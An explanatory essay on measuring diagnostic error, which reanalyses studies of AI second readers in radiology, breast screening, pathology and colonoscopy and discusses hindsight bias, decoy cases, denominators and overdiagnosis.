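Most medical disagreements can't be settled by checking a calculation, so someone has to re-examine the evidence. Reviewers who know how the case ended are prone to hindsight bias, which *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes as overestimating how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time.

Pathologists have long worried about this in reviews of Pap smears, which laboratories examine for early signs of cervical cancer. When a woman develops a serious abnormality, a laboratory may re-examine her earlier slides. Paxton (2015) quotes a pathologist saying that such reviews can find something atypical in as many as 50% to 90% of cases. In one lawsuit, an expert witness spent about 90 minutes on four slides, while a laboratory worker would normally spend at most 10 minutes on each. The witness may have spent some of that time taking photographs,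 but the abnormal cells may also have been hard to find.

Breast screening researchers face the same problem with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at each woman's screening mammogram before they saw the one taken for her diagnosis. They also put cancers with "minimal signs" in a separate category, so that a faint trace visible only in hindsight did not count as a miss.

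These radiologists still knew that every woman had cancer. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew this classified some interval cancers as positive more often than reviewers who saw the same kind of mammogram in their routine work.

### Decoy cases

To reduce hindsight bias, researchers can mix the disputed cases with decoys, whose correct answers they already know, and ask reviewers to judge them all without telling them which cases are disputed. Jack Bierig, a lawyer who helped develop American guidelines for reviewing disputed Pap smears, compares this to a police line-up, in which the witness has to pick the suspect out of a group.

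Decoys also show how often reviewers see problems in healthy patients. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) asked five radiologists to reread 239 scans from a Norwegian trial. At least two reviewers marked as possibly abnormal 39 of the 91 scans (43%) from women whose next screening revealed cancer, and 43 of 90 scans (48%) from women whose next screening was clear. Without the decoys, the 43% might have looked like a miss rate.

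The reviewers' threshold for marking a scan was low, since even "probably benign" counted. They later discussed the marked scans knowing the diagnoses, and agreed that 17 of the 91 cancers (19%) had been obvious enough to count as missed.

The count also depended on how many reviewers had to agree. Of the 91 scans, 57% were marked by at least one of the five reviewers, but only 27% were marked by at least three. One reviewer marked 16 scans and another marked 45, so a hospital that relied on a single reviewer could have got either number.

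Even careful reviewers may call a cancer "missed" when the first expert did not overlook it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists reviewed mammograms of interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme, mixed with 90 normal mammograms. They judged that 37 of 119 cancers were potentially missed. But in 15 of those 37 cases, the programme had already sent the woman for further tests, which did not find the cancer, so its radiologists can hardly have been certain that those mammograms were clear.

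To settle disagreements with an AI this way, a hospital would hide the AI's and the expert's readings from the reviewers. Some of the decoys could be a random sample of the scans on which the two agreed, so that the review would also check the agreements.

Hiding the AI's output matters because reviewers may defer to it. A British company that reports scans for hospitals took a weaker precaution when it tested a program that detects bleeding in the brain (*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*). One radiologist judged each case, looking first at the scan and then at the original report and the AI's image. This order prevents deference only if the radiologist reaches a verdict before seeing the report and the AI's image.

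Blinding can also fail. When the physicians in Kano guessed which plan the health worker had revised with AI, they were right 58% of the time, and they gave better ratings to plans they thought were AI-assisted. They may have been deferring to the AI or assuming that the better plan was the assisted one. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the study's results.

Researchers can also withhold too much information from reviewers. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, the radiologists who set the reference standard saw neither the AI's output nor the patient's history, earlier reports or other scans. If a radiologist ignores a shadow because an earlier scan shows it is an old scar, reviewers without that scan might wrongly conclude she missed something. Ideally, reviewers would have all the information she had at the time, but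 would not know her conclusion, the AI's conclusion or what happened to the patient.

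## What have AI second readers found in radiology?

Estimates of radiologists' error rates predate AI. Commonly quoted figures are 3% to 5% of reports in daily practice and 20% to 30% for complex examinations. Researchers usually get such figures by having a second radiologist reread the scans, so the figures measure disagreement between two people, either of whom could be wrong. Topff and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1% to 3% of an everyday mix of normal and abnormal scans.

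High and low estimates of radiologists' error rates can describe the same department. If one scan in ten shows an abnormality and radiologists miss 30% of these abnormalities, those misses make only 3% of all their reports wrong.

Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study by Aidoc, the company whose program rechecked the Berlin head CTs. The study covered more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, and specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones their colleagues had written with AI. They found discrepancies that probably mattered for the patient in 4.4% of the CT reports and 4.8% of the chest X-ray reports written without AI. Aidoc was testing a product that drafts reports, so it stood to gain from a high error rate without AI, although the blinding made it less likely that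 this interest influenced the ratings.

### Chest X-rays

The Dutch audit of 25,104 chest X-rays by Topff and colleagues produced a far lower number. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor, Oxipit, reviewed the X-rays it flagged and found 47 clinically relevant misses. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these, or 0.14% of all the X-rays. They rejected seven because the abnormality was not clearly there, three because it was already known and had not changed, and two because it was not clinically important.

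Aidoc's 4.8% is more than 30 times Oxipit's rate, partly because the two studies looked for different things. Aidoc's reviewers rated every report and could object to anything in it. Oxipit's software looked only for seven kinds of missed finding, such as nodules, rib fractures and collapsed lungs, and any misses it did not flag went uncounted.

Oxipit's reviewer also spent only about three seconds on the average flag, without access to earlier X-rays. This may have been reasonable, since most of the flags were obviously false. But the hospitals' radiologists saw only the 47 X-rays that the reviewer passed on, and nobody else checked the other 5,242 flagged X-rays. In three seconds, the reviewer could have missed a faint nodule that the first radiologist had also overlooked.

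Of the 35 confirmed misses, 25 were nodules, and 13 of those measured at least a centimetre. The original reports had mentioned a nodule or mass on another 1,224 X-rays, so the radiologists missed 2% of the known cases (25 of 1,249).

Topff and colleagues also cite two earlier audits of X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. One found relevant abnormalities on 2.4% of 4,208 X-rays, and the other found important ones on 11.3% of 2,407. These rates are higher than the Dutch one, but leaving out X-rays reported as abnormal explains little of the difference. Even if all 35 Dutch misses had been on X-rays reported as normal, the miss rate for that group would be only 0.2%. Both earlier audits used a selection of X-rays, which may have contained more abnormalities than a hospital's ordinary work.

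An audit at a single NHS trust in England covered CT scans as well as chest X-rays. Two lead radiologists judged the AI's flags without knowing who had written each report. They found missed rib fractures on 0.02% of chest X-rays. On CT, the rates of missed findings ranged from 0.28% for blood clots in the lungs to 0.92% for emphysema, a form of lung damage. About one in 18 of the AI's rib fracture flags was correct, compared with nearly half of its emphysema flags.

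### Bleeding in the brain

Järlevi and colleagues compared three AI programs on 3,902 head CTs in Stockholm, and reviewers confirmed 176 bleeds. The first radiologist had missed 24 of these (13.6%), close to the Berlin rate of 10.9%. The hospital already had a second radiologist reread every scan within a few days, which caught 16 of the 24. At least one AI program detected each of the remaining eight, so standard double reading missed at least 4.5% of the bleeds.

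A hospital without routine double reading would have measured very different miss rates for the same radiologists and scans, depending on which program it used. Aidoc's program detected 17 of the first radiologist's 24 misses, while a competing program, whose maker asked to remain anonymous, detected three. An audit with Aidoc's program would have put the miss rate at 10.1% (17 of 169 known bleeds), compared with 1.9% (3 of 155) with the competing program.

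In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022) used Aidoc's program to check 2,916 head CTs from a trauma centre in Melbourne. The program flagged 20 scans that the radiologists had reported as free of bleeding, and one neuroradiologist reviewed them. Ten flags were false alarms and one was unclear. The other nine scans showed real bleeding, but a separate report had already described it in two cases, and in three it was a normal result of surgery.

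That leaves four missed bleeds. Zia and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.07% because they count only the two patients who had no follow-up scan. In the other two, a later scan showed that the bleeding had resolved. The radiologists still missed those bleeds, so 0.14% is the better figure for errors. In a later sample from the same hospital, 14.7% of scans showed a bleed. At that rate, the 2,916 scans in the audit would have contained about 430 bleeds, and the radiologists would have missed about 1% of them. The true miss rate is probably somewhat higher, because the program missed about one bleed in seven in the later sample, and nobody rechecked the audit scans it had marked as clear.

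Patients who have just had a clot removed from a brain artery are at high risk of bleeding, and doctors need to rule it out before giving them drugs that prevent new clots. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (Endler, Ouaret and colleagues, 2026) examined 495 scans of such patients in Salzburg. Two radiologists set the reference standard, finding bleeding on 197 scans. Routine reports had missed 16 of these (8.1%), and Aidoc's AI program had missed eight (4.1%). The program raised 46 false alarms, compared with 11 in the reports.

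The neuroradiologists who wrote the reports could see the AI's output, so the 8.1% is not an unaided miss rate. Nobody recorded whether they looked at the output. If a report left out a bleed that the AI had marked, the neuroradiologist may have ignored the output or considered and rejected it. The two reference radiologists knew the AI's result and the report's findings, and could look at later scans, which revealed some bleeds that had been very faint at first. Five of the 16 misses were scattered pinpoint bleeds, which don't necessarily rule out early treatment with blood thinners.

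AI does not always help radiologists find more bleeds. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a study of Aidoc's program on 9,954 head CTs. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2024), radiologists with AI were not significantly more sensitive than those without it.

The British reporting company that audited its bleed-detection program was also well placed to measure its radiologists' errors. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 auditors reviewed a random sample of 1,315 head CTs, including scans on which the report and the AI had agreed. When an auditor disagreed with the original report, the company logged a discrepancy. But the published evaluation, which employees of the software's maker co-wrote, covers only the AI's errors.

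### Brain aneurysms and liver tumours

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that may cause no symptoms until it bursts. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a study of 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries at Northwell Health, an American hospital system. The radiologists worked without seeing the AI's results, as in shadow mode. Aidoc's program detected 84.6% of the aneurysm cases, including 55 that the radiologists had not reported. The radiologists detected 71.8%, but when they reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the AI.

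These percentages imply about 195 known cases, of which 110 were found by both the radiologists and the AI, 30 by the radiologists alone, and 55 by the AI alone. The radiologists therefore missed 55 of the 195, or 28%. The capture-recapture formula suggests that both missed another 15 cases (30 × 55 / 110), which would raise the radiologists' miss rate to 70 of 210, or 33%.

Aidoc publishes a similar result on its website, from 2,615 scans at a specialist hospital. The program flagged 34 possible aneurysms that were absent from the reports, and at least two of three neuroradiologists confirmed 23 of them. The 20.9% increase in detection given in the abstract is really the miss rate, because it is 23 divided by all 110 known aneurysms. The radiologists had reported 87, so detection would have increased by 26%. Most of the missed aneurysms measured 3 mm or less.

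Miss rates for aneurysms also depend on how certain a finding has to be to count as an aneurysm. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, a study of routine brain MRI scans at a university hospital, the original reports had left out 67 of 71 possible aneurysms, or 94%. An AI program detected 63 of those 67. The reference readers rated 14 of the 63 as certain aneurysms and 15 as likely ones. They thought the other 34 were probably not aneurysms, so a radiologist who left them out may have made the right decision.

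Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, tested their own AI system on 10,333 patients during routine care. As an additional reader of CT scans, it helped radiologists identify 51 lesions that they had overlooked, 15 of them malignant. That is about 5 overlooked lesions and 1.5 cancers per 1,000 patients. The hospitals amended 37 reports and referred 22 cases to a team of specialists. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 15 cancers doctors would soon have found anyway.

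### Counting missed breast cancers with a randomised trial

An audit of disagreements can't count a cancer that both the radiologists and the AI overlook. A randomised trial partly avoids this problem by assigning women to two groups at random, so that both should contain about the same number of cancers, detected or not. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the European standard. The other group has screening with AI. If radiologists find extra cancers in the AI group, standard reading has probably missed a similar number in the other group. The researchers then count the interval cancers in each group.

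*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of this kind. In one group, an AI program scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms, and one radiologist read the rest. The trial therefore tests the combined effect of using AI to replace some of the human reading and to check the rest.

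The table combines the published rates with the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
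| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Standard double reading failed to detect 26% of the known cancers. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening or grow afterwards, so this figure is not an error rate for radiologists. In the Swiss review of interval cancers, radiologists judged that fewer than a third had potentially been missed.

Even a difference this large takes a long time to establish. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, the radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that could still have been due to chance.

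### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

In MASAI, screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. That drop could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Even a 35% drop would account for fewer than half of the extra cancers.

Some of the others are probably cancers that standard screening would have found at the next round, one and a half to two years later. Some may instead be overdiagnosed, meaning they are real cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. A biopsy confirms that such a tumor is cancer, so an audit would count it as a miss by the radiologists, even though the woman would have been better off if nobody had found it.

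The AI group had 420 known cancers and the standard group had 355, a difference of 65. If none of the extra 65 was overdiagnosed, about as many cancers must have gone undetected in the standard group, which means double reading missed about 38% of the cancers there. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, the share of cancers that matter missed by double reading stays near 26%.

An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets the extra cancers found as a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is weak, since a harmless, slow-growing cancer is also likely to be small and not to have spread. The interval cancers are better evidence of a benefit. The AI group had fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though Gommers and colleagues present these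 differences only as descriptive results. If the differences are real, AI helped to find some dangerous cancers early, because finding harmless ones would not reduce the number of interval cancers.

Overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in two German studies. The larger, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), is an observational study of 461,818 women. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, and often used it for those the software had already tagged as normal. After a statistical correction for this, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

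More than half of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. A Danish programme also found more cancers after it introduced AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the share of tumours no larger than a centimetre rose from 36.6% to 44.9%, which could reflect either earlier detection or overdiagnosis.

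The German software also showed an alert if a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that the programme would have missed them without the alerts.

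The smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), avoids this uncertainty. Two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's score. A panel then discussed every mammogram that either radiologist or the AI considered suspicious. The women turned out to have 115 breast cancers. A single radiologist found 76.5% of them on average, a pair found 91.3%, and only the AI found the remaining ten.

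Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. The panel had to discuss 861 more mammograms and recall 149 more women for tests to find the extra ten.

### Why the results range from 0.1% to over 10%

The table shows each study's misses as a share of all examinations and as a share of known cases. Several of the percentages were calculated from the published counts.

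| Study | Examinations | Misses | Share of examinations | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues | 25,104 chest X-rays | 35 findings | 0.14% | 2% (nodules only) |
| Zia and colleagues | 2,916 head CTs | 4 bleeds | 0.14% | About 1% |
| Järlevi and colleagues, first radiologist | 3,902 head CTs | 24 bleeds | 0.6% | 13.6% |
| Järlevi and colleagues, both radiologists | 3,902 head CTs | 8 bleeds | 0.2% | 4.5% |
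| Endler and colleagues, AI visible | 495 head CTs | 16 bleeds | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Northwell, in Imaging Technology News | 3,856 artery scans | 55 aneurysm cases | 1.4% | 28% |
| Aidoc (vendor) | 2,615 artery scans | 23 aneurysms | 0.9% | 21% |
| Lehnen and colleagues, two radiologists | 15,356 mammograms | 10 cancers | 0.07% | 8.7% |
| Gommers and colleagues, standard group | 52,872 women | 93 interval cancers | 0.18% | 26% |

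As in Berlin, most of the range comes from the choice of denominator, especially in screening, where fewer than 1% of women have a detectable cancer. A hospital can quote the share of examinations to reassure patients, while a company can quote the share of cases to sell software, and both numbers would be accurate.

The shares of known cases still differ widely, partly because some cases are much easier to spot than others. Aneurysms of 3 mm, for example, are harder to see than most bleeds. Many of the Melbourne scans were repeat scans of patients whose bleeding was already on record, and a radiologist is unlikely to overlook a bleed that has already been reported. Järlevi and colleagues used only each patient's first scan and excluded anyone with a recent head CT. Their first reader was also usually a resident.

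The measured miss rate also depends on follow-up. Lehnen and colleagues did not wait for interval cancers, so they could count only the cancers that someone had found at screening. Two radiologists missed 8.7% of those. The MASAI researchers followed women for two years, but did not have an AI recheck the standard group's mammograms, and arrived at a miss rate of 26%. The lower German rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the German radiologists were better.

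These figures don't show whether the radiologists were overconfident. The chest X-ray, head CT and German mammography studies recorded what radiologists concluded but not how sure they were, and the published summaries of the MASAI, liver and aneurysm studies mention no confidence ratings. Lehnen and colleagues came closest to recording confidence, because their radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. But the study used these grades only to decide which mammograms the panel should discuss. For the ten cancers that neither radiologist flagged, the grades might have shown whether the radiologists had rated the mammogram "probably benign" or seen nothing suspicious.

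## What has AI rechecking found in pathology and colonoscopy?

Several of the radiology studies scored radiologists against pathologists' diagnoses. When a radiologist suspects breast cancer, a doctor takes a tissue sample, and a pathologist examines thin slices of it under a microscope to determine whether the patient has cancer. If the pathologist misses the cancer, the patient goes untreated, and a study may count the radiologist's correct suspicion as a false alarm.

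Laboratories may also check cancer diagnoses more carefully than benign ones. At Maccabi Healthcare Services, an Israeli health provider, a second pathologist reviewed every prostate biopsy that the first had called cancerous. Only one pathologist signed off each of the other 60%, according to a conference poster by Laifenfeld and colleagues at Maccabi and the software company Ibex. This arrangement catches false alarms but not missed cancers.

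### Disagreement among pathologists

Before AI, researchers studied pathologists' errors by giving the same slides to many pathologists. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from a set of 240. Three leading specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every biopsy. The possible diagnoses included atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it.

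| Specialists' diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The pathologists agreed with the specialists on 75.3% of 6,900 readings. But when the three specialists worked alone, they had all given the same diagnosis for only 75% of the biopsies. Elmore and colleagues add that there is no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' do.

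Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases twice, six months apart. They repeated their first diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of in situ cancers, but for only 53% of cases with atypia. So when an AI program disagrees with a pathologist about atypia, the pathologist is not necessarily wrong.

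The 75% figure also understates agreement in ordinary work. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and in situ cancer, and the pathologists saw only one slide per case and couldn't order extra stains or consult a colleague. Pathologists interviewed by Titus objected that real practice is quite different. Medical Xpress' *Pathologists often disagree on breast biopsy results when diagnosing DCIS* (2016) reports that disagreement on a single slide fell to about 8% after researchers adjusted the results to match the usual mix of patients. The ASCO Post reports 97.1% agreement for women with a benign diagnosis and no atypia, who are the majority.

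Unlike the radiology audits, this study asked the experts how confident they were in each diagnosis. On a six-point scale, the pathologists chose one of the three more confident ratings for 5,640 readings and agreed with the specialists on 79% of them. They agreed on 60% of the other 1,260. (The paper's table labels the confident group "low", apparently because 1 was the most confident rating.) So the pathologists' confidence was some guide to their accuracy, but about 70% of the disagreements were on readings they were more confident about.

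These numbers can't show whether the pathologists were overconfident, because a six-point rating is not a probability. Elmore and colleagues also asked the pathologists whether they would want a second opinion, which is closer to a decision they make at work. They did not want one for 4,449 readings, and about 800 of these (18%) differed from the specialists' diagnosis. Some of the 800 were probably disputes over atypia with no clear right answer. But in a laboratory without routine double reading, a single pathologist would have signed each of those reports.

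### Breast biopsies at Maccabi

In December 2019, Maccabi began using Ibex's software to recheck breast biopsies. A pathologist diagnosed each case as usual while the software analysed scanned images of the slides. If it found signs of something more serious than the pathologist had reported, it raised an alert and marked the area for a pathologist to review.

Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022) report results for 5,954 cases from March 2020 to June 2021 in *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*. Some of the researchers worked for Ibex.

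| Pathologist's first diagnosis | AI suspected | Cases with an alert | Slides with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Invasive cancer | 272 | 363 |
| Benign | In situ cancer or atypia | 237 | 333 |
| In situ cancer or atypia | Invasive cancer | 81 | 136 |

These counts are a poor measure of how often the pathologists were wrong, because Maccabi had set the program to flag roughly the most suspicious 5% of slides. The program would have raised hundreds of alerts even if the pathologists had made no mistakes.

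Three quarters of the alerts required no change to the diagnosis. Many pointed to dead fat tissue or harmless growths that resemble cancer. The other quarter led pathologists to order more sections or stains, and 2% of those led to a request for a third opinion.

Sandbank and colleagues do not report how many diagnoses changed. They mention "several" missed cancers and describe four amended reports. If only those four diagnoses changed, Maccabi needed about 150 alerts for each one, counting each case once for each type of alert. If every alert that led to more tests also changed the diagnosis, it needed only four alerts per changed diagnosis. The true number could be anywhere between the two.

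This omission matters because the adjusted American results suggest that specialists would have disagreed with about 130 of Maccabi's 4,485 benign diagnoses (2.9%), if its pathologists differed from specialists as often as the American ones did. This estimate is rough at best, because Maccabi's pathologists could look at several slides per case and order stains.

None of the four amended reports had described an invasive cancer as benign. In one, the pathologist had diagnosed in situ cancer in a 30-year-old woman and noted a suspicion that it had begun to invade the surrounding tissue. After the alert, the pathologist found several invasive areas, and further tests affected the choice of treatment. In another, the pathologist had already reported a tiny invasive area and a tumour in a lymph node. After the alert, the invasive area proved to be larger than a millimetre. The other two reports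 changed from benign to atypia, the category on which pathologists agree least.

The first of these pathologists had put a doubt in writing, so the error showed little sign of overconfidence. A simple count of amended reports would not separate this case from one in which the pathologist had been certain.

### Prostate biopsies

Maccabi had started with prostate biopsies. Ibex described its program as the first AI diagnostic system in routine use in a pathology laboratory, although a neural network called PAPNET had rechecked Pap smears in the 1990s.

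Before the launch, Laifenfeld and colleagues ran the program on 136 randomly selected biopsies that pathologists at three institutions had called benign. It found cancer in four (2.9%), including two of the 80 biopsies from Maccabi. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 7%.

The error rate of 2 in 80 is the share of benign reports that were wrong, not the share of cancers that pathologists missed. At Maccabi, about 60 in every 100 biopsies were benign, so that error rate means pathologists missed 1.5 cancers for every 40 they found. The miss rate would be about 4%, or higher if the program also missed some cancers.

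The two Maccabi patients had small spots of low-grade cancer. Two years later, doctors diagnosed both with higher-grade cancer and removed their prostates. An earlier diagnosis might have helped them, but the higher-grade cancer may have been somewhere the first biopsy did not sample, or may have developed later.

The program went live in March 2018. In 941 cases, it raised 560 cancer alerts, and 51 of them led to extra sections or stains. Laifenfeld and colleagues describe one changed diagnosis, a low-grade cancer in a 55-year-old man whose biopsy the pathologist had called benign.

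A pathologist may leave a spot of cancer on a slide unreported without having missed it. UPMC's *Artificial Intelligence Identifies Prostate Cancer* (2020), a hospital press release about a test of the program, mentions six slides it flagged that expert pathologists had not noted. The senior researcher, Rajiv Dhir, said that a pathologist may already have seen enough cancer elsewhere in the patient's samples to recommend treatment.

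da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, had better evidence of who was right. They rechecked biopsies from 100 patients in Brazil with a program called Paige Prostate, and compared its results with the joint diagnosis of two pathologists. Whenever the two differed, the laboratory cut new sections from the stored tissue and stained them to reveal cancer. Despite the word "independent" in the title, several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the program.

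The program flagged 39 samples that the pathologists had called benign. Eleven contained cancer or a lesion that needed follow-up, 27 were benign, and one was a data-entry error. The program missed cancer in two samples where the pathologists had found it.

In three of the 50 patients who turned out to have cancer, only the flagged sample contained anything suspicious. The local pathologist and both pathologists who reviewed the slides had missed these three cancers, which were all low-grade. None of the 11 lesions measured more than 0.7 mm, and most were under 0.5 mm.

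Unlike the Berlin researchers, da Silva and colleagues also checked some of the slides on which the program and all the pathologists had agreed. They stained 113 of these slides, chosen at random, and found no errors. At 95% confidence, the error rate among such slides could still be as high as about 2.6%.

### A second reading that changes the first

The most recent evidence comes from routine work at three NHS hospitals in England, where Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) introduced the AI program Paige Prostate, as described in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. For 386 cases at two of the hospitals, the pathologist recorded a diagnosis, then saw the program's output. Certain kinds of disagreement had to go to a second pathologist, and the first pathologist could also ask for a second opinion. The third hospital stopped using this procedure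 after 11 cases because it took too much time.

The pathologists changed 21 of the 386 diagnoses (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the grade, which describes how aggressive a cancer looks. Local panels judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's care.

| Study | Disagreements or alerts reviewed | Diagnoses changed | Reviews per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbank and colleagues, breast | Up to 590 | At least 4 | Between 4 and 150 |
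| da Silva and colleagues, prostate | 39 | 11 samples | 3.5 |
| Browning and colleagues, prostate | 158 | 21 | 7.5 |

Browning and colleagues estimate that similar use across the UK could improve the reports of 3,000 to 5,000 patients a year. The estimate assumes that each change was a correction, but the second pathologist knew the first one's opinion, and no panel established the right answer. The program agreed with the pathologists about grades roughly as often as pathologists agree with one another, so some of the 19 new grades may be no more accurate than the old ones.

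Only two patients' diagnoses changed from benign to something worse. One had a suspicious patch that fell short of cancer, and the other had a tiny low-grade cancer. The pathologist had noticed the second patient's spot, thought it was probably benign, and considered ordering a stain. But the pathologist expected the AI to flag the spot and waited for its output. Browning and colleagues say the pathologist would have ordered the stain if there had been no AI.

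The pathologist had seen the spot and had doubts about it, but an audit log would show this as a cancer that the pathologist missed and the AI caught. The log would misrepresent the error and make the pathologist seem more confident than they were.

A diagnosis recorded before the AI's output appears is therefore not quite the same as one made without AI. Knowing that a check is coming could also make pathologists more cautious. At one hospital, they labelled 9.2% of cases as suspicious but not definitely cancer when they recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, compared with 6.0% before the AI was introduced and 3.9% when they could see its output from the start. Browning and colleagues suggest that some pathologists may have looked harder so that the AI would not find something they had missed, though the differences could be random. Maccabi's pathologists also knew about the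 program, but the Brazilian pathologist who made the original diagnoses had finished before the study began.

### Examining the same bowel twice

A pathology laboratory keeps its slides, so another reader can examine the same evidence years later. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. But an adenoma hidden behind a fold may never appear on the video, in which case rechecking the recording would not reveal it.

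In a tandem trial, doctors examine the same patient twice in a row, and anything new they find the second time is something they missed the first time. Wallace, Sharma and colleagues (2022) ran such a trial with 230 patients in Italy, the UK and the US, reported in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia*. Each patient had a standard colonoscopy and one in which AI pointed out possible growths, on the same day and in random order.

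| | Standard first, then AI | AI first, then standard |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 114 | 116 |
| Adenomas found first time | 167 | 208 |
| Adenomas found only second time | 80 | 38 |
| Miss rate of first examination | 32.4% | 15.5% |
| Patients with adenomas found only second time | 13 | 3 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that AI roughly halved the miss rate, but their comparison makes AI look better than it is. Each examination's misses were counted by a second examination, which used AI only if the first had not. Examinations without AI are less sensitive, so more of the misses made with AI went unnoticed.

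A calculation like the one for the Berlin head scans can correct for this. Assume that both groups had the same number of adenomas, *N*, and that each kind of examination finds the same share of adenomas whether it comes first or second. The standard examination left *N* − 167 adenomas behind in its group, and the AI examination should have found 208/*N* of those:

(*N* − 167) × 208/*N* = 80, so *N* ≈ 271

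The same calculation gives 269 adenomas for the other group. With about 270 in each group, the standard examination missed 38% and the one with AI missed 23%. Both rates are higher than the published ones, and AI reduced the miss rate by about 40%, not by half. As with the Berlin bleeds, the true miss rates are probably higher still, because both examinations tend to miss the same adenomas.

A second trial, *Deep Learning Computer-aided Polyp Detection Reduces Adenoma Miss Rate* (2022), was done in the US. According to Physician's Weekly, the adenoma miss rate was 31.3% when the standard examination came first and 20.1% when the AI-assisted one did. For sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer, the rates were 42.1% and 7.1%. Those two percentages could come from counts as small as 8 of 19 and 1 of 14, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

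The same endoscopist performed both examinations in the American trial. She knew where she had already looked, and could have been less thorough the first time because she would be examining the patient again. An endoscopist who has come to rely on AI might also do worse without it, which would raise the miss rate for standard colonoscopy.

### Did the missed growths matter?

Most missed adenomas would probably not have harmed the patient within ten years. In the trial by Wallace and colleagues, the standard examination found nothing in 13 of 114 patients (11%) who had at least one adenoma. But about 1% of patients develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy, according to Wallace and colleagues, quoted in Zona Médica's *AI-assisted colonoscopy increases adenoma detection rate*. They call missed growths the most important cause of these cancers, so a small share of the misses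 does serious harm.

AI greatly reduced misses of the growths that are hardest to see. For growths no larger than 5 mm, the miss rate was 35.8% with the standard examination first and 15.9% with AI first. For flat growths, the rates were 45.8% and 16.8%. Cesare Hassan, who led the trial, told The Hospitalist (2022) that the improvement came from "subtle, small lesions". Mayo Clinic's *AI-assisted colonoscopies reduce miss rate by 50 percent* says larger studies are needed to establish whether AI reduces misses of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer.

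Tandem trials are poorly suited to showing which missed adenomas are dangerous. The endoscopist removes the ones she finds on the second examination, so nobody learns what they would have become. To find out, researchers would have to follow many patients who each had one examination, with or without AI, and count the later cancers.

### What each method can count

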